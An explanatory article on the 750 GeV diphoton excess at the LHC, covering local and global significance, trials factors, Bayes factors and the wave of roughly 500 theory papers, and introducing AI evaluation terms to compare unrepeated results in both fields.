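# The 750 GeV diphoton excess and the reporting and rechecking of AI evaluation results

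## What was the 750 GeV excess, and what is an AI evaluation result?

The 750 GeV diphoton excess was a surplus of photon pairs in data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a proton accelerator near Geneva run by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Two experiments there, ATLAS and CMS, reported it in December 2015. An *excess* means more events than the ordinary explanation predicts, and this one was near a mass of 750 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), where physicists knew of no particle. Physicists state particle masses in units of energy. A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV, and that of the Higgs boson, which the same two experiments discovered in 2012, is 125 GeV. A particle at 750 GeV would have been the first outside the Standard Model, the theory that describes the known elementary particles. The excess had disappeared by August 2016, when the experiments had several times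 as much data.

Tests of AI systems can also produce striking results from small amounts of data, and people sometimes build on those results before anyone has repeated the tests. Comparing the two cases requires some terms from both fields.

### From December 2015 to August 2016

On 15 December 2015, two days after the LHC's beams circulated for the last time that year, ATLAS and CMS presented their results. The collider had reached a record energy of 13 teraelectronvolts (TeV, or thousands of GeV), up from 8, but the experiments had collected only about an eighth as much data as in its first run, from 2010 to 2012. Each experiment presented around 30 analyses, and both had a bump in nearly the same place in their analysis of photon pairs. CERN's *ATLAS and CMS present their 2015 LHC results* (2015) described the excess as slight and deferred judgment until the 2016 data were available.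 A day later, CERN's *Update on ATLAS and CMS latest results* (2015) called coincidence the most probable explanation, since each experiment was studying hundreds of distributions of this kind.

Interest grew anyway, because two separate detectors had recorded a bump at about the same mass. *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (Physics Today, 2016) gives its significance as 3.6 sigma at ATLAS and 2.6 at CMS. Sigma measures how unlikely a bump that large would be if there were no new particle, and a discovery requires five. Those figures are for a bump at that exact mass, and the excess is much less significant after allowing for all the other masses where one could have appeared.

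In March 2016 both experiments presented refined analyses at the Moriond conference in La Thuile, Italy. CMS added collisions recorded in 2015 while its superconducting magnet was off because of contaminants in the plant that supplies its liquid helium. The December analysis had left these collisions out. The detector could still measure photon energies with the magnet off, because photons carry no electric charge and a magnetic field does not bend them. The added data and a better calibration raised the sensitivity of the search by about 20%, according to CERN Courier's *CMS updates its search for diphoton resonances* (2016), and the excess remained. ATLAS ran a second version of its search, aimed at a different type of particle, and found a similar excess, though ATLAS (2016) noted that the two versions drew largely on the same events. CERN (2016) wrote after the meeting that the signal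 was still too weak to be conclusive.

Meanwhile, theorists wrote some 500 papers on what the particle might be, according to *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016). The experimenters were more cautious. In *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions*, published in June, the CMS Collaboration (2016) described a "modest excess" and asked for more data. On 5 August, at a conference in Chicago, both experiments showed results from the 2016 collisions, and neither had a significant excess at 750 GeV. CERN (2016) announced the same day that the hint "has not reappeared" and so looked like a statistical fluctuation.

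### How physicists look for a particle in photon pairs

A heavy new particle would decay long before it could reach a detector, so physicists look for what it decays into. Pairs of photons are convenient to look for because the detectors measure photon energies precisely and ordinary processes produce only a moderate number of high-energy pairs.

From the energies of the two photons, E₁ and E₂, and the angle θ between them, physicists calculate the pair's *invariant mass*, m:

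m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

(with the speed of light set to 1). If both photons came from one particle, m equals that particle's mass, however fast it was moving. Two 375 GeV photons moving in opposite directions give 750 GeV. Pairs of unrelated photons give values of m scattered over the whole range.

Most photon pairs are *background*, meaning that they come from known processes rather than a new particle. Colliding protons produce photon pairs directly, and sometimes a jet (a spray of other particles) is misidentified as a photon. Heavier pairs are rarer than lighter ones, so a histogram of background masses slopes smoothly downwards. A new particle would add a bump at its own mass. The Higgs boson first showed up as an excess of photon pairs at 125 GeV, and Symmetry's *LHC bump fades with more data* (2016) pointed out that the experimenters could not tell from a handful of events whether they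 were seeing another new particle or ordinary variation.

An excess is measured against a background curve, so the curve matters as much as the bump. CMS described the slope of its 2015 data with the function m^(a + b log m), with a and b fitted to the data. Physicists then compare how well the smooth curve fits the histogram with and without an added peak, and repeat the comparison at many masses. The main ATLAS search covered masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV. CMS also fixed its rules for accepting photons before anyone looked at the masses in the search region, which removed one way of accidentally enlarging a bump.

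The excitement was based on few events. In *Search for resonances in diphoton events*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2016) reported that its main search accepted 2,878 photon pairs with masses above 200 GeV, of which 31 fell between 700 and 840 GeV. The collaboration expected about seven pairs from background alone in the narrower window from 720 to 780 GeV.

### P-values, sigma and the five-sigma convention

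With numbers this small, chance alone can produce a bump. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if nothing new is there. *Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023) illustrates this with someone who calls ten coin tosses and gets eight wrong. If the coin is fair and the caller is just guessing, the probability of eight or more wrong calls is 5.5%, which is the p-value.

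Particle physicists usually convert the p-value into *sigma*, the symbol for a standard deviation. A result of Z sigma has a p-value equal to the probability that a random draw from a bell-shaped normal curve lands more than Z standard deviations above the average. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) points out that this only restates the p-value in a form that gives a better feel for very small probabilities.

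| Significance | p-value | Odds if nothing new is there | Customary word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 0.023 | about 1 in 44 | none |
| 3 sigma | 0.00135 | about 1 in 741 | evidence |
| 5 sigma | 0.000000287 | about 1 in 3.5 million | discovery |

These odds are for surpluses only. Some physicists also count equally large deficits, which doubles the probability (2 sigma becomes about 1 in 22), so published odds for the same number of sigma can differ by a factor of two.

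The five-sigma rule is a convention. According to *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013), journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything weaker, mainly because many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared when more data came in. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the argument to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who held that for an experimenter a bump below about five sigma "constitutes only a call for a repeat of the experiment". The high threshold also gives some protection against errors in the apparatus or the calculation. If such errors dominate the uncertainty and are twice as large as physicists estimated, a result reported as five sigma is really 2.5 sigma.

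Lyons thinks a single threshold is too blunt. His 2013 note gives a graded list, meant to provoke discussion, in which a process the Standard Model already predicts would need three sigma and neutrinos that travel faster than light would need more than eight.

The threshold is easy to misread. When CERN announced the Higgs boson, several newspapers reported that there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that the result was a fluke. Understanding Uncertainty's *Explaining 5-sigma for the Higgs* goes through these reports one by one. The p-value is the probability of the data, assuming that nothing new is there. The probability that nothing new is there, given the data, is a different quantity that depends on how plausible the new thing was beforehand.

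Outside particle physics, the standard of evidence is usually much lower. Researchers commonly call a result *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 0.05 and *non-significant* otherwise. Grosso and colleagues note that Ronald Fisher, the statistician behind the 5% level, presented it as a matter of convenience.

Researchers use a p-value to judge whether there is an effect, and a *confidence interval* to give a range of plausible values for its size, given the data. Strictly, the 95% in a "95% confidence interval" describes the method used to calculate it. If many teams repeated the experiment and used this method, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

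### What goes into an AI evaluation result

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The system is usually a language *model*, a very large network of numbers adjusted during training to turn input text into suitable output text. A *checkpoint* is a copy of those numbers saved at one point in training. Developers keep adjusting their models, so two checkpoints with the same product name can score differently.

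The most common form of test is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, and a rule for scoring them. The model receives each task as a *prompt*, which contains the question and any instructions or worked examples. The test software, or *harness*, sends the prompts, sets limits on time and length, supplies tools such as a calculator or a web browser, extracts the answer from the model's output and marks it. These details affect the score. For example, a harness that reads only the last line of the output will mark a correct answer wrong if it appears earlier.

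In an *agent task*, the model takes many steps towards a goal, for instance by running commands on a computer, reading the output and choosing the next command. A single attempt may take hours.

A *run* is one complete pass of a model through a test, or one attempt at one agent task. Two runs of the same checkpoint on the same test can differ, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a long agent task, one different word near the start can change the outcome considerably. Training also involves chance, since it normally begins from random numbers and takes the training data in random order. The *training seed* is the number that fixes those choices, and the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. A claim about a training method, rather than about one finished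 model, therefore requires knowing how much results vary between seeds. A *single-run result* is a finding from one run, or one training seed, with no measure of how much results vary between runs or seeds.

Take a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score on the whole pool is roughly

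70% ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100),

or 61% to 79%. Now a newer checkpoint gets 76 right on another 100 questions from the same pool. The six-point gap is worth about one sigma, so it is non-significant by the usual custom, although the newer checkpoint may well be better.

In an *uplift trial*, researchers randomly assign volunteers to do a task with or without help from an AI system. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. The amount of data depends mainly on the number of volunteers, who are much harder to find than benchmark questions.

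Evaluators use all these methods for two kinds of finding. A capability finding concerns what a model can do, such as repair 31 of 50 faulty programs (an invented example). A safety finding concerns whether a system behaves acceptably, or whether the safeguards around it hold. For example, an agent might use a password without permission in one of 40 attempts at an office task. The two kinds overlap, since an uplift trial may measure how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work, which is a capability, while its readers mostly want to know whether the model is dangerous.

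Physicists did a great deal of work on the 750 GeV diphoton excess while it was unconfirmed, and it then disappeared as more data came in. Do AI results that are non-significant, or that rest on a single run, also attract work and then disappear with more data? Should researchers who report such results say what would trigger a recheck?

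## How unlikely was the excess?

ATLAS reported a *local significance* of 3.9 sigma and a *global significance* of 2.1 sigma for its bump. The local figure means that background alone would produce a bump that large, at the exact mass and width where this one appeared, about once in 21,000 repetitions of the experiment. The global figure is for a bump that large anywhere in the range ATLAS searched, which background alone would produce about once in 56 repetitions.

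Lyons uses Stonehenge to illustrate the difference. An archaeologist noticed that a line through two of the large stones pointed at a particular ancient monument in France, and calculated that this would be very unlikely if the builders had placed the stones at random. But Stonehenge has many pairs of stones and the world has many ancient monuments, so the chance that some pair points at some monument is above 50%.

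### The ATLAS calculation, step by step

ATLAS's main search was for a particle without spin (intrinsic angular momentum), which would send its photons out equally in all directions. Photons from background pairs of the same mass tend to stay closer to the beam line. ATLAS therefore counted only pairs in which one photon had a transverse energy (energy directed across the beam) of more than 40% of the pair's mass, and the other more than 30%. According to *Search for resonances in diphoton events*, this improved the expected sensitivity by more than 20% for masses above 600 GeV.

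The next step was to fit a smooth background curve to the whole histogram. ATLAS used

f(x) = N (1 − x^(1/3))^b x^a,

where x is the pair's mass divided by the collision energy, N sets the overall number of pairs, and the data determine a and b. The wrong curve can create a false bump, so ATLAS tested this one on simulated data that contained only background. It fitted the curve plus a peak, and kept the function only because the false peaks stayed below 20% of the statistical uncertainty on a real one. An extra parameter did not improve the fit to the real data enough to justify including it. The fitted curve gave the expected background of about seven pairs near 750 GeV, and a separate method based on simulated collisions gave almost the same number.

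ATLAS then added a peak whose mass, size (the number of extra pairs) and width could be adjusted. A short-lived particle's decays spread over a range of masses, and the shorter its life, the wider the range. ATLAS tried masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and widths from practically zero to 10% of the mass.

To compare the fits with and without a peak at each mass and width, physicists use the statistic

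q₀ = −2 ln [ L(no peak) / L(best peak) ].

L is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under a given curve, and the fit readjusts the background for each curve, with or without a peak. For a fixed mass and width, the local significance is approximately the square root of q₀. It was largest, at 3.9 sigma, for a mass near 750 GeV and a width of 45 GeV, which corresponds to a q₀ of about 15. The data are about 2,000 times as probable under the best curve with that peak as under the best curve without one.

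The local significance depended considerably on the particle's assumed width. For a narrow particle, it was only 2.9 sigma. A wide peak fitted the ATLAS events better, but trying many widths also made a good fit by chance more likely.

To find how often background alone would produce such a significant bump anywhere in the search, ATLAS simulated many datasets containing only background. It searched each one the same way it had searched the real data, with mass, width and size free to vary, and recorded the most significant bump. About 1.8% of these datasets had a bump at least as significant as the real one. This fraction is the global p-value, and it corresponds to 2.1 sigma.

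The calculation held up well to scrutiny. ATLAS checked the events near 750 GeV and found no fault in how it had identified the photons or measured their energies. Its estimates of systematic error changed the local significance by only about 0.1 sigma. In January 2016 a group of outside physicists claimed that a different background function fitted the data better and reduced the excess to two sigma. *Cet obscur objet du désir* (2016), seminar slides from the following month, pointed out serious errors in that analysis. The group had ignored the empty bins at high mass and had not let the total number of background events vary in the fit. Correcting these errors restored the ATLAS result. *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS* (2016) also found that more complicated background functions did not reduce the significance much.

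### The CMS figures

CMS reported a weaker excess at first, with a local significance of 2.6 sigma in December 2015. Its March update raised the local significance in the 13 TeV data to about 2.9 sigma. In slides on the result, Craig (2016) put the excess at about ten events and the global significance at less than one sigma. CMS reached its best-known figures, 3.4 sigma local and 1.6 sigma global, by adding its 8 TeV data from 2012.

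The ATLAS figures also changed between December and June. Strassler, a physicist who took notes during the December talks, recorded a local significance of 3.6 sigma for a narrow particle, the number most news reports used. By June it had fallen to 2.9 sigma.

| Result | Local significance | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, December 2015, narrow particle | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| ATLAS, December 2015, any width | 3.9 | 2.3 |
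| ATLAS, June 2016, narrow particle | 2.9 | not given |
| ATLAS, June 2016, any width | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| CMS, December 2015, 13 TeV data | 2.6 | not given here |
| CMS, March 2016, 13 TeV data | 2.9 | below 1 |
| CMS, June 2016, 8 and 13 TeV data | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The ATLAS and CMS data also favored different particle widths. The significance of the CMS excess was highest for a narrow particle and fell to 2.3 sigma for a wide one, whereas the ATLAS excess was more significant for a wide particle.

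### The trials factor

The *trials factor* is the global p-value divided by the local one. For ATLAS, the local significance of 3.9 sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00005 and the global significance of 2.1 sigma to about 0.018, so the factor is roughly 370. For CMS it is about 160.

The simplest case is a search of N separate places, each with the same small probability p of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm is

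1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ Np,

so the trials factor is about N. (The same arithmetic applies to someone who gives an AI model many tests and reports the most striking score.) But a mass histogram has no separate places, since a peak at 750 GeV overlaps with one at 755. A CMS explainer by the physicist Tommaso Dorigo gives a rule of thumb: divide the range of masses by the width of the peak. For a 45 GeV peak in the ATLAS range, that is 1,800 / 45, or 40.

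The real factor was about nine times that. One reason is that ATLAS also tried much narrower peaks, and a narrow peak fits into many more places. Another is that the trials factor increases with the size of the bump, as a method from the physicists Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells makes clear. Imagine plotting q₀ against mass for a dataset with only background. The result is a jagged line, and each time it climbs through some level c, chance has produced another bump of that size. The global p-value is then at most

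p(global) ≤ p(local) + n(c),

where n(c) is the average number of climbs through level c. Large bumps are so rare that counting them directly would take around ten million simulations at the five-sigma level. Small ones are common, so physicists count climbs through a low level c₀ in about a hundred simulations and extrapolate:

n(c) = n(c₀) e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

As c rises, the local p-value falls slightly faster than n(c), so their ratio goes up. Grosso and colleagues give the result for a search over mass alone as

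trials factor ≈ 1 + R √(π/2) Z,

where Z is the local significance and R is the number of effectively independent regions in the search range. In Gross and Vitells's own example R is 5.58, which makes the factor about 15 for a two-sigma bump and 29 for a four-sigma one. The ATLAS search also varied the width, so this formula does not apply to it directly. ATLAS relied on its full simulations and used a two-dimensional version of the method as a check. CMS took a shortcut and counted how often the significance curve from its real data crossed a level of 0.5 sigma. It then used simulations to correct for the different widths and spins it had tried.

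A trials factor lowers the significance of a weak result more than that of a strong one, because at lower significance each sigma changes the probability by a smaller factor. When ATLAS discovered the Higgs boson, a trials factor of about 100 reduced the significance from 5.9 sigma to 5.1. A trials factor of 370 would have reduced it to about 4.8, while the same factor reduced the 750 GeV excess from 3.9 sigma to 2.1.

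### What the global figure leaves out

The global figure of 2.1 sigma covers only the histogram that ATLAS searched. It doesn't allow for bumps in other histograms, such as those for pairs of electrons or pairs of jets, which would have caused just as much excitement. Grosso and colleagues point out that the right correction depends on who is asking. A graduate student may count only the masses in one analysis and find a bump remarkable, while the head of the laboratory might count every analysis at every experiment and find the same bump ordinary.

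Physicists can correct for many histograms at once by simulating the whole search procedure. They can do this for searches like one in which ATLAS sorted events into 704 classes and looked for anything unusual. But nobody does it for everything a laboratory publishes, and by convention the global p-value covers only the range the analysts chose.

In *What Makes A Discovery?*, Hooper (2023) treated the ATLAS excess as a confirmation of the CMS one and multiplied the CMS local probability, 0.0003, by the ATLAS global probability, 0.018. The result is about 5 in a million, or 4.4 sigma by the convention used here (Hooper gives 4.6, which matches the convention that also counts deficits). Taken at face value, this is close to a discovery. But physicists have carried out many thousands of searches at the LHC, and correcting for them by a factor of 10,000 would raise the probability to about 5%,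 which Hooper calls "a bit unlikely" but far from implausible.

The factor of 10,000 is an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on it: with a factor of 1,000, the probability would be 0.5%. There is no agreed way to choose between these factors, because many of the searches overlap and it is unclear which ones would have attracted similar attention. Hooper's calculation does show that a result that seems extremely unlikely to be a coincidence can be fairly ordinary once the alternatives are reasonably counted.

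### The case for taking the excess seriously

Some physicists thought the global figures understated the evidence. *After the hangover* (2016), a theorist's blog post from July, when rumours already suggested that the excess had gone, defended the interest in it. The post put the combined local significance of the ATLAS and CMS data from both energies at 4.4 sigma. It conceded that the LHC experiments make so many measurements that some will look improbable, but pointed out that global significances, unlike local ones, are hard to combine across experiments. ATLAS's global 2.1 sigma allows for a bump at any mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV. Once ATLAS had reported a bump at 750 GeV, a CMS bump at the same mass no longer needed that allowance, so it was stronger evidence than CMS's global 1.6 sigma suggests.

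The agreement between ATLAS and CMS was weaker than it looked. Buckley (2016), in *Wide or Narrow?*, combined six sets of their published data and found a local significance of about 4.0 sigma. For a narrow particle, he calculated 3.6 sigma from ATLAS's 13 TeV data alone and 3.9 after adding CMS's. Full agreement would have given about 4.8. The masses agreed, but ATLAS's signal was larger than CMS's, and the sizes were incompatible at about two sigma. For a wide particle, adding the CMS data reduced the significance from 3.9 to 3.4. These figures are approximate because Buckley worked from published histograms and left out systematic errors.

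He also noted that the larger ATLAS signal was probably an upward fluctuation even if the particle was real. He wrote that his paper would not have existed without such a fluctuation in at least one dataset.

As a rough guide, the ATLAS trials factor of 370 would reduce a local significance of 4.4 sigma to about 2.9, and 4.0 sigma to about 2.3, though a proper combination would have its own factor. The combined evidence from the two experiments still seems somewhat stronger than the evidence from ATLAS alone, but well short of a discovery, even before allowing for other searches.

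ATLAS's older 8 TeV data were a further problem, because they should have contained at least as many photon pairs from a 750 GeV particle as the new 13 TeV data. Collisions at 8 TeV would produce the particle less often, by a factor of 4.7 if it came from gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) and 2.7 if it came from light quarks and antiquarks. But ATLAS had more than six times as much data at 8 TeV.

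ATLAS re-analysed those collisions and found a small excess of 1.9 sigma in its main search. In the version aimed at a spin-2 particle, it found none. How serious the mismatch was depended on the particle:

| Type of wide particle | Mismatch if gluons produce it | Mismatch if light quarks produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Spin 0 | 1.2 sigma | 2.1 sigma |
| Spin 2 | 2.7 sigma | 3.3 sigma |

*After the hangover* called the tension "mild", which is reasonable for a spin-0 particle produced by gluons. CMS's older data contributed about as much as its newer data to its 3.4 sigma. Buckley likewise found that the 8 TeV data did not lower the combined significance for a narrow particle of this kind, although they did for one produced by light quarks. One version of the particle therefore fitted all the data tolerably well, but physicists had picked it out after seeing which versions fitted badly, and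 no trials factor allowed for this.

### A Bayesian answer

None of these p-values is the probability that the particle existed. To work towards that, Fowlie (2016), in *Bayes-factor of the ATLAS diphoton excess*, calculated how far the ATLAS data should have shifted opinion. The *Bayes factor* is

P(data | Standard Model plus new particle) / P(data | Standard Model alone).

The odds someone should give the particle afterwards are the odds they gave it beforehand multiplied by this number, so a value above 1 favours the particle and a value below 1 counts against it.

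| ATLAS data | Bayes factor for the particle |
|---|---|
| 8 TeV | 0.71 |
| 13 TeV, 2015 | 4.6 |
| 8 TeV and 13 TeV, 2015 | 7.7 |
| 8 TeV and 13 TeV, including 2016 | 0.73 |

At its strongest, the evidence increased the particle's plausibility relative to the Standard Model by a factor of about eight. This counts as "substantial" but below "strong" on a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. The 2016 data reversed the result, but the new factor of 0.73 is only very weak evidence against a particle of this general type.

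The best peak made the 2015 data about 2,000 times as probable, but ATLAS could identify that peak only after looking at the data. Fowlie's factor for the same data is only 4.6 because it is an average over all the masses, widths and sizes that seemed possible in advance, and most of those peaks fit the data badly. Averaging over the possible masses has much the same effect as a trials factor. The combined factor of 7.7 is larger than 0.71 × 4.6 because the two datasets depend on the same unknown mass and width, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

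How likely a physicist should have thought the new particle was in early 2016 depended on how likely they thought it was before seeing the data. The ATLAS data alone multiplied the odds by 7.7, which should have raised a 1% chance to about 7%. Hooper recalls that even the greatest enthusiasts put the chance at about 50%. To reach that from the ATLAS data alone, they would have needed to start at about 11%, which is high for a particle that nobody had predicted.

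The Bayes factor also depends on judgement. Fowlie spread his prior probabilities for mass and width evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a width of 0.1 to 1 GeV was as likely as one of 1 to 10 GeV. Spreading them evenly on an ordinary scale raised the factor from 7.7 to 39.7, mainly because this gave more probability to the large width that ATLAS saw. He considered that choice "somewhat dishonest", since there were theoretical reasons to expect a narrow particle. The other changes he tried mattered much less. He left out CMS because its search, which divided the events into many categories, was hard to reproduce. Including it could have raised the factor.

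### Why five sigma, and whether it should apply everywhere

The excess was below five sigma by all of these measures. Lyons gives four traditional reasons for requiring five sigma: earlier effects have vanished, errors may be underestimated, a bump can appear in many places, and most proposed new particles are unlikely to exist.

Physicists were already concerned in 1968 about the large number of places where a bump could appear. In the survey behind the five-sigma rule, Rosenfeld estimated that particle physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A four-sigma bump has odds of about 1 in 32,000, so chance alone would produce several a year, but it would produce a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Grosso and colleagues also recount a test from that period with a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones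 drawn from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

Plausibility matters because a likelihood ratio only multiplies the odds someone started with. Lyons gives the example that physicists would need extremely strong evidence from the LHC before they believed that proton collisions violated energy conservation. Hooper makes the same point about the Higgs boson, which physicists accepted almost immediately at about five sigma, partly because they had expected it to exist.

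Another argument is that the threshold mainly protects against mistakes. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that, once physicists have corrected for the number of places they searched, chance is no longer the main concern above around three sigma. The question is then whether they are seeing new physics or an uncontrolled error. The 750 GeV excess had a global significance of only 2.1 sigma, so chance remained the obvious explanation.

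These reasons apply to some experiments much more than others, which is why Lyons prefers graded thresholds. An experiment that measures a single number, such as the magnetism of the muon (a heavier relative of the electron), tests for an effect in only one place. He considers it illogical to penalise such an experiment because others search many places, and suggests four sigma. For supersymmetry, a theory with many possible new particles of unknown mass, he suggests seven.

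A fixed threshold also works badly as data accumulate. Suppose physicists expect 1 event from background alone and 10 if a new particle exists. If they see 10, the result is 5.2 sigma above background and matches the prediction for the particle exactly. With ten times as much data, they would expect 10 events from background alone and 100 with the particle. If they then saw 31, the result would be 5.3 sigma above background, but it would be about 100 million times more probable under background alone than with the particle. Lyons concludes that the threshold should rise with the amount of data, but he knows of no obvious way to do this.

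Physicists also disagree about whether the local or the global significance should have to reach five sigma. In practice they use the local one, partly because there is no unique definition of "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues, who include Lyons, now recommend the global one, since a local five sigma can be only three or four after correction. They also want analysts to state exactly where they looked whenever they report a global p-value. Lyons had suggested in his 2013 note that physicists drop the threshold and just quote the p-values, though he suspected that people would still want a yes-or-no answer.

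## Why did about 500 papers follow?

Theorists published explanations of the excess on the day ATLAS and CMS announced it. *What is the γγ resonance at 750 GeV?* (2015), a 45-page paper, is dated 15 December. Scientific American reported at least ten papers within a day, although many physicists warned that the bump could be a fluke. Some authors probably started work before the announcement. The CMS physicist Tommaso Dorigo recalled in a Science 2.0 post (2016) that word of something odd in the photon data had spread beyond CERN before the talks.

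### The growth of the follow-up wave

Alessandro Strumia, a theorist at CERN and the University of Pisa, co-wrote the 45-page paper and kept a running total of this *follow-up wave*, the papers that took the unconfirmed excess as their starting point. He showed the total under the heading "The Gold Rush" in two talks, *The γγ resonance at 750 GeV* (2016) in March and *A γγ resonance at 750 GeV?* (2016) in July. The last row of the table gives the round figure physicists were using when the excess disappeared.

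| Date | Papers so far | New papers per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2015 | 10 | |
| 25 December 2015 | 101 | 10 |
| 1 January 2016 | 137 | 5 |
| 1 February 2016 | 212 | 2.4 |
| 1 March 2016 | 263 | 1.8 |
| 1 June 2016 | 411 | 1.6 |
| Early August 2016 | about 500 | about 1.4 |

The totals are approximate. Up to March, Strumia counted papers that cited the December result, including some that mentioned it only in passing. For June he used a wider search that also included papers with words such as "diphoton" in their titles. In *X(750)*, a talk on the lessons of the episode, the theorist Sanz put the number at only about 300.

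### Backović's model

Particle physicists call a surge of papers on an unconfirmed result "ambulance chasing". In March 2016 Mihailo Backović, a theorist at the Catholic University of Louvain, tried to predict how large this one would get. His *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* (2016) is partly a joke (he thanks the Belgian railways for the delays that gave him time to finish it), but it contains a real forecast.

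Backović treated the number of new papers on day t as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the usual description of random, independent events that happen at some average rate. He assumed that interest in the topic and the supply of unused ideas both run down, so the average must fall towards zero. The simplest choice is a/t, where a is a constant. The expected total after T days is then

N(T) = a (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) = a H(T),

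where H(T) is the T-th *harmonic number*. Authors post fewer papers at weekends and over Christmas, so he added a second constant, b, to stretch the time axis:

N(T) = a H(bT).

The first 50 days of data gave a = 77.9 and b = 0.104 per day. Harmonic numbers grow like a logarithm, so the predicted total never stops rising, but each doubling of the time since the announcement eventually adds only about 54 papers. On 1 June, 169 days after the announcement, bT is 17.6. A standard formula extends H to fractions and gives H(bT) = 3.47, so the predicted total is 271 papers.

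The full forecast was 271 ± 33 papers by 1 June and 304 ± 34 by 1 September, with ranges of two standard deviations either way. Backović also tried a version in which interest falls exponentially. It fitted the complete histories of earlier episodes better on average but was worse at forecasting, because its predicted total levels off soon after the data end. For the 750 GeV excess, the prediction levelled off at 186 papers, which the real total soon passed.

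Strumia counted 411 papers by 1 June. An early version of his review of the subject, reproduced in Mariotti (2016), *The Di-photon excitement at the LHC*, called this a "4.2σ excess" of papers. He seems to have divided the difference between his count and the model's prediction by 33, which is two standard deviations in the model, so the difference was actually more than eight standard deviations.

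Different ways of counting explain part of the forecast's error. Backović's formula gives about 212 papers for 1 March, when Strumia had already counted 263. The forecast did better on Backović's own count. CP3's *Chasing the 750 di-gamma excess* (2016), the web page where he tracked the forecast, shows the total staying within the two-sigma range for about 130 days. He announced on 10 May that the forecast was failing.

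He and Strumia both blamed the Moriond conference in March, where ATLAS and CMS presented their refined analyses. Backović had assumed that no significant announcement would come before the summer. If they were right, interest in an anomaly fades between announcements and revives with each new one, even one that changes the evidence only slightly.

Strumia's totals support this only in part. They don't show a second rush, although a short one might not be visible in three-month totals. From March to June theorists wrote about 1.6 papers a day, slightly fewer than in February, whereas the formula implied about 0.6. New data at Moriond would explain why the rate barely fell, but so would interest that fades more slowly than 1/t. Backović found in May that the same formula still fitted all the data once he readjusted a and b, but a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many slowly rising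 totals.

### Why theorists joined in

The measurement was unusually simple. In *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess*, a review from May 2016, Strumia argued that no experimental or theoretical error could have produced the bump. Experimenters only had to identify two photons and measure their energies and directions, and the main background process cannot make a peak. That left either a great discovery or the biggest statistical fluctuation in decades. The argument against error is reasonable, but it does not rule out chance.

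It was also easy to invent a particle that fitted. Photons interact directly only with charged particles, so a neutral particle can decay into photons only with the help of charged ones. Theorists therefore added one neutral particle and some heavy charged particles that also interact through the strong force, in what Strumia called "the everybody's model". Two gluons in the colliding protons produce the neutral particle through a brief loop of the heavy ones, and it decays into two photons through a similar loop. Known particles could not form these loops. If top quarks did, the new particle would decay into top quarks about 100,000 times as often as into photons, and the experiments would have detected those decays.

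Ordinary charges and couplings could explain the excess if the particle was narrow. If it was as wide as the ATLAS data suggested, it had to decay into photons at least 100 times as readily, which required many new particles, large charges or very strong couplings. Strumia thought the hint of a large width was too weak to build models on yet. He added that theorists had explored models with a new strong force anyway, "because of their own interest".

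Schmidt-Hoberg (2016), in *Particle physics going 'gaga'*, called it "almost too simple" to write down a working model. The most familiar version of supersymmetry could not explain the excess, but versions with added particles could, as could many other theories. The particle could be narrow or wide, have spin 0 or 2, and be elementary or made of smaller parts, and each combination could be the subject of a paper. Theorists could fit almost any bump this way, which helps explain the number of papers but also makes a good fit very weak evidence that the bump was real.

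Many people discounted the trials factor because ATLAS and CMS agreed. In Live Science's *Glimpse of Possible New Particle Intrigues Physicists*, the theorist Nomura said that the look-elsewhere effect mattered less because both detectors had found the events. Strumia wrote in his review that the factor might be 100, 1,000 or 10,000, depending on how many similar searches one includes, but added, "We don't need to address such details". The choice of factor mattered a good deal, as it did in Hooper's calculation. Dorigo doubted that the two experiments were fully independent, since their managements talk to each other when there is something worth mentioning.

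Physicists had also been looking for a clue to physics beyond the Standard Model for 30 years, as Falkowski, the theorist who wrote *After the hangover*, pointed out. For *Probing novelty at the LHC*, Ritson (2019) interviewed physicists involved in the episode and found that they most valued novelty that violated expectations and was hard to fit into existing knowledge. She connects this with a worry among physicists that their field lacked promising directions. In slides from May 2016, McCullough (2016), another author of the 45-page paper, listed a statistical fluctuation as "a minimal explanation" and then promised to stop repeating the caveat "if it is real". He wrote that his job was to speculate and that it would be crazy to ignore this excess.

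The least flattering explanation is that theorists wanted citations. Backović thought that most ambulance chasers were motivated by science but that ambition played a strong part, because careers in particle physics depend heavily on citation counts. Authors who publish early have the most to gain, since everyone who writes later has to cite them. Strumia's review cites 369 papers in a single sentence about the interest in the excess. (Backović took part too. Backović, Kulkarni and colleagues (2016), in *Cornering diphoton resonance models at the LHC*, published their own contribution three days before the experiments showed that the excess had gone.)

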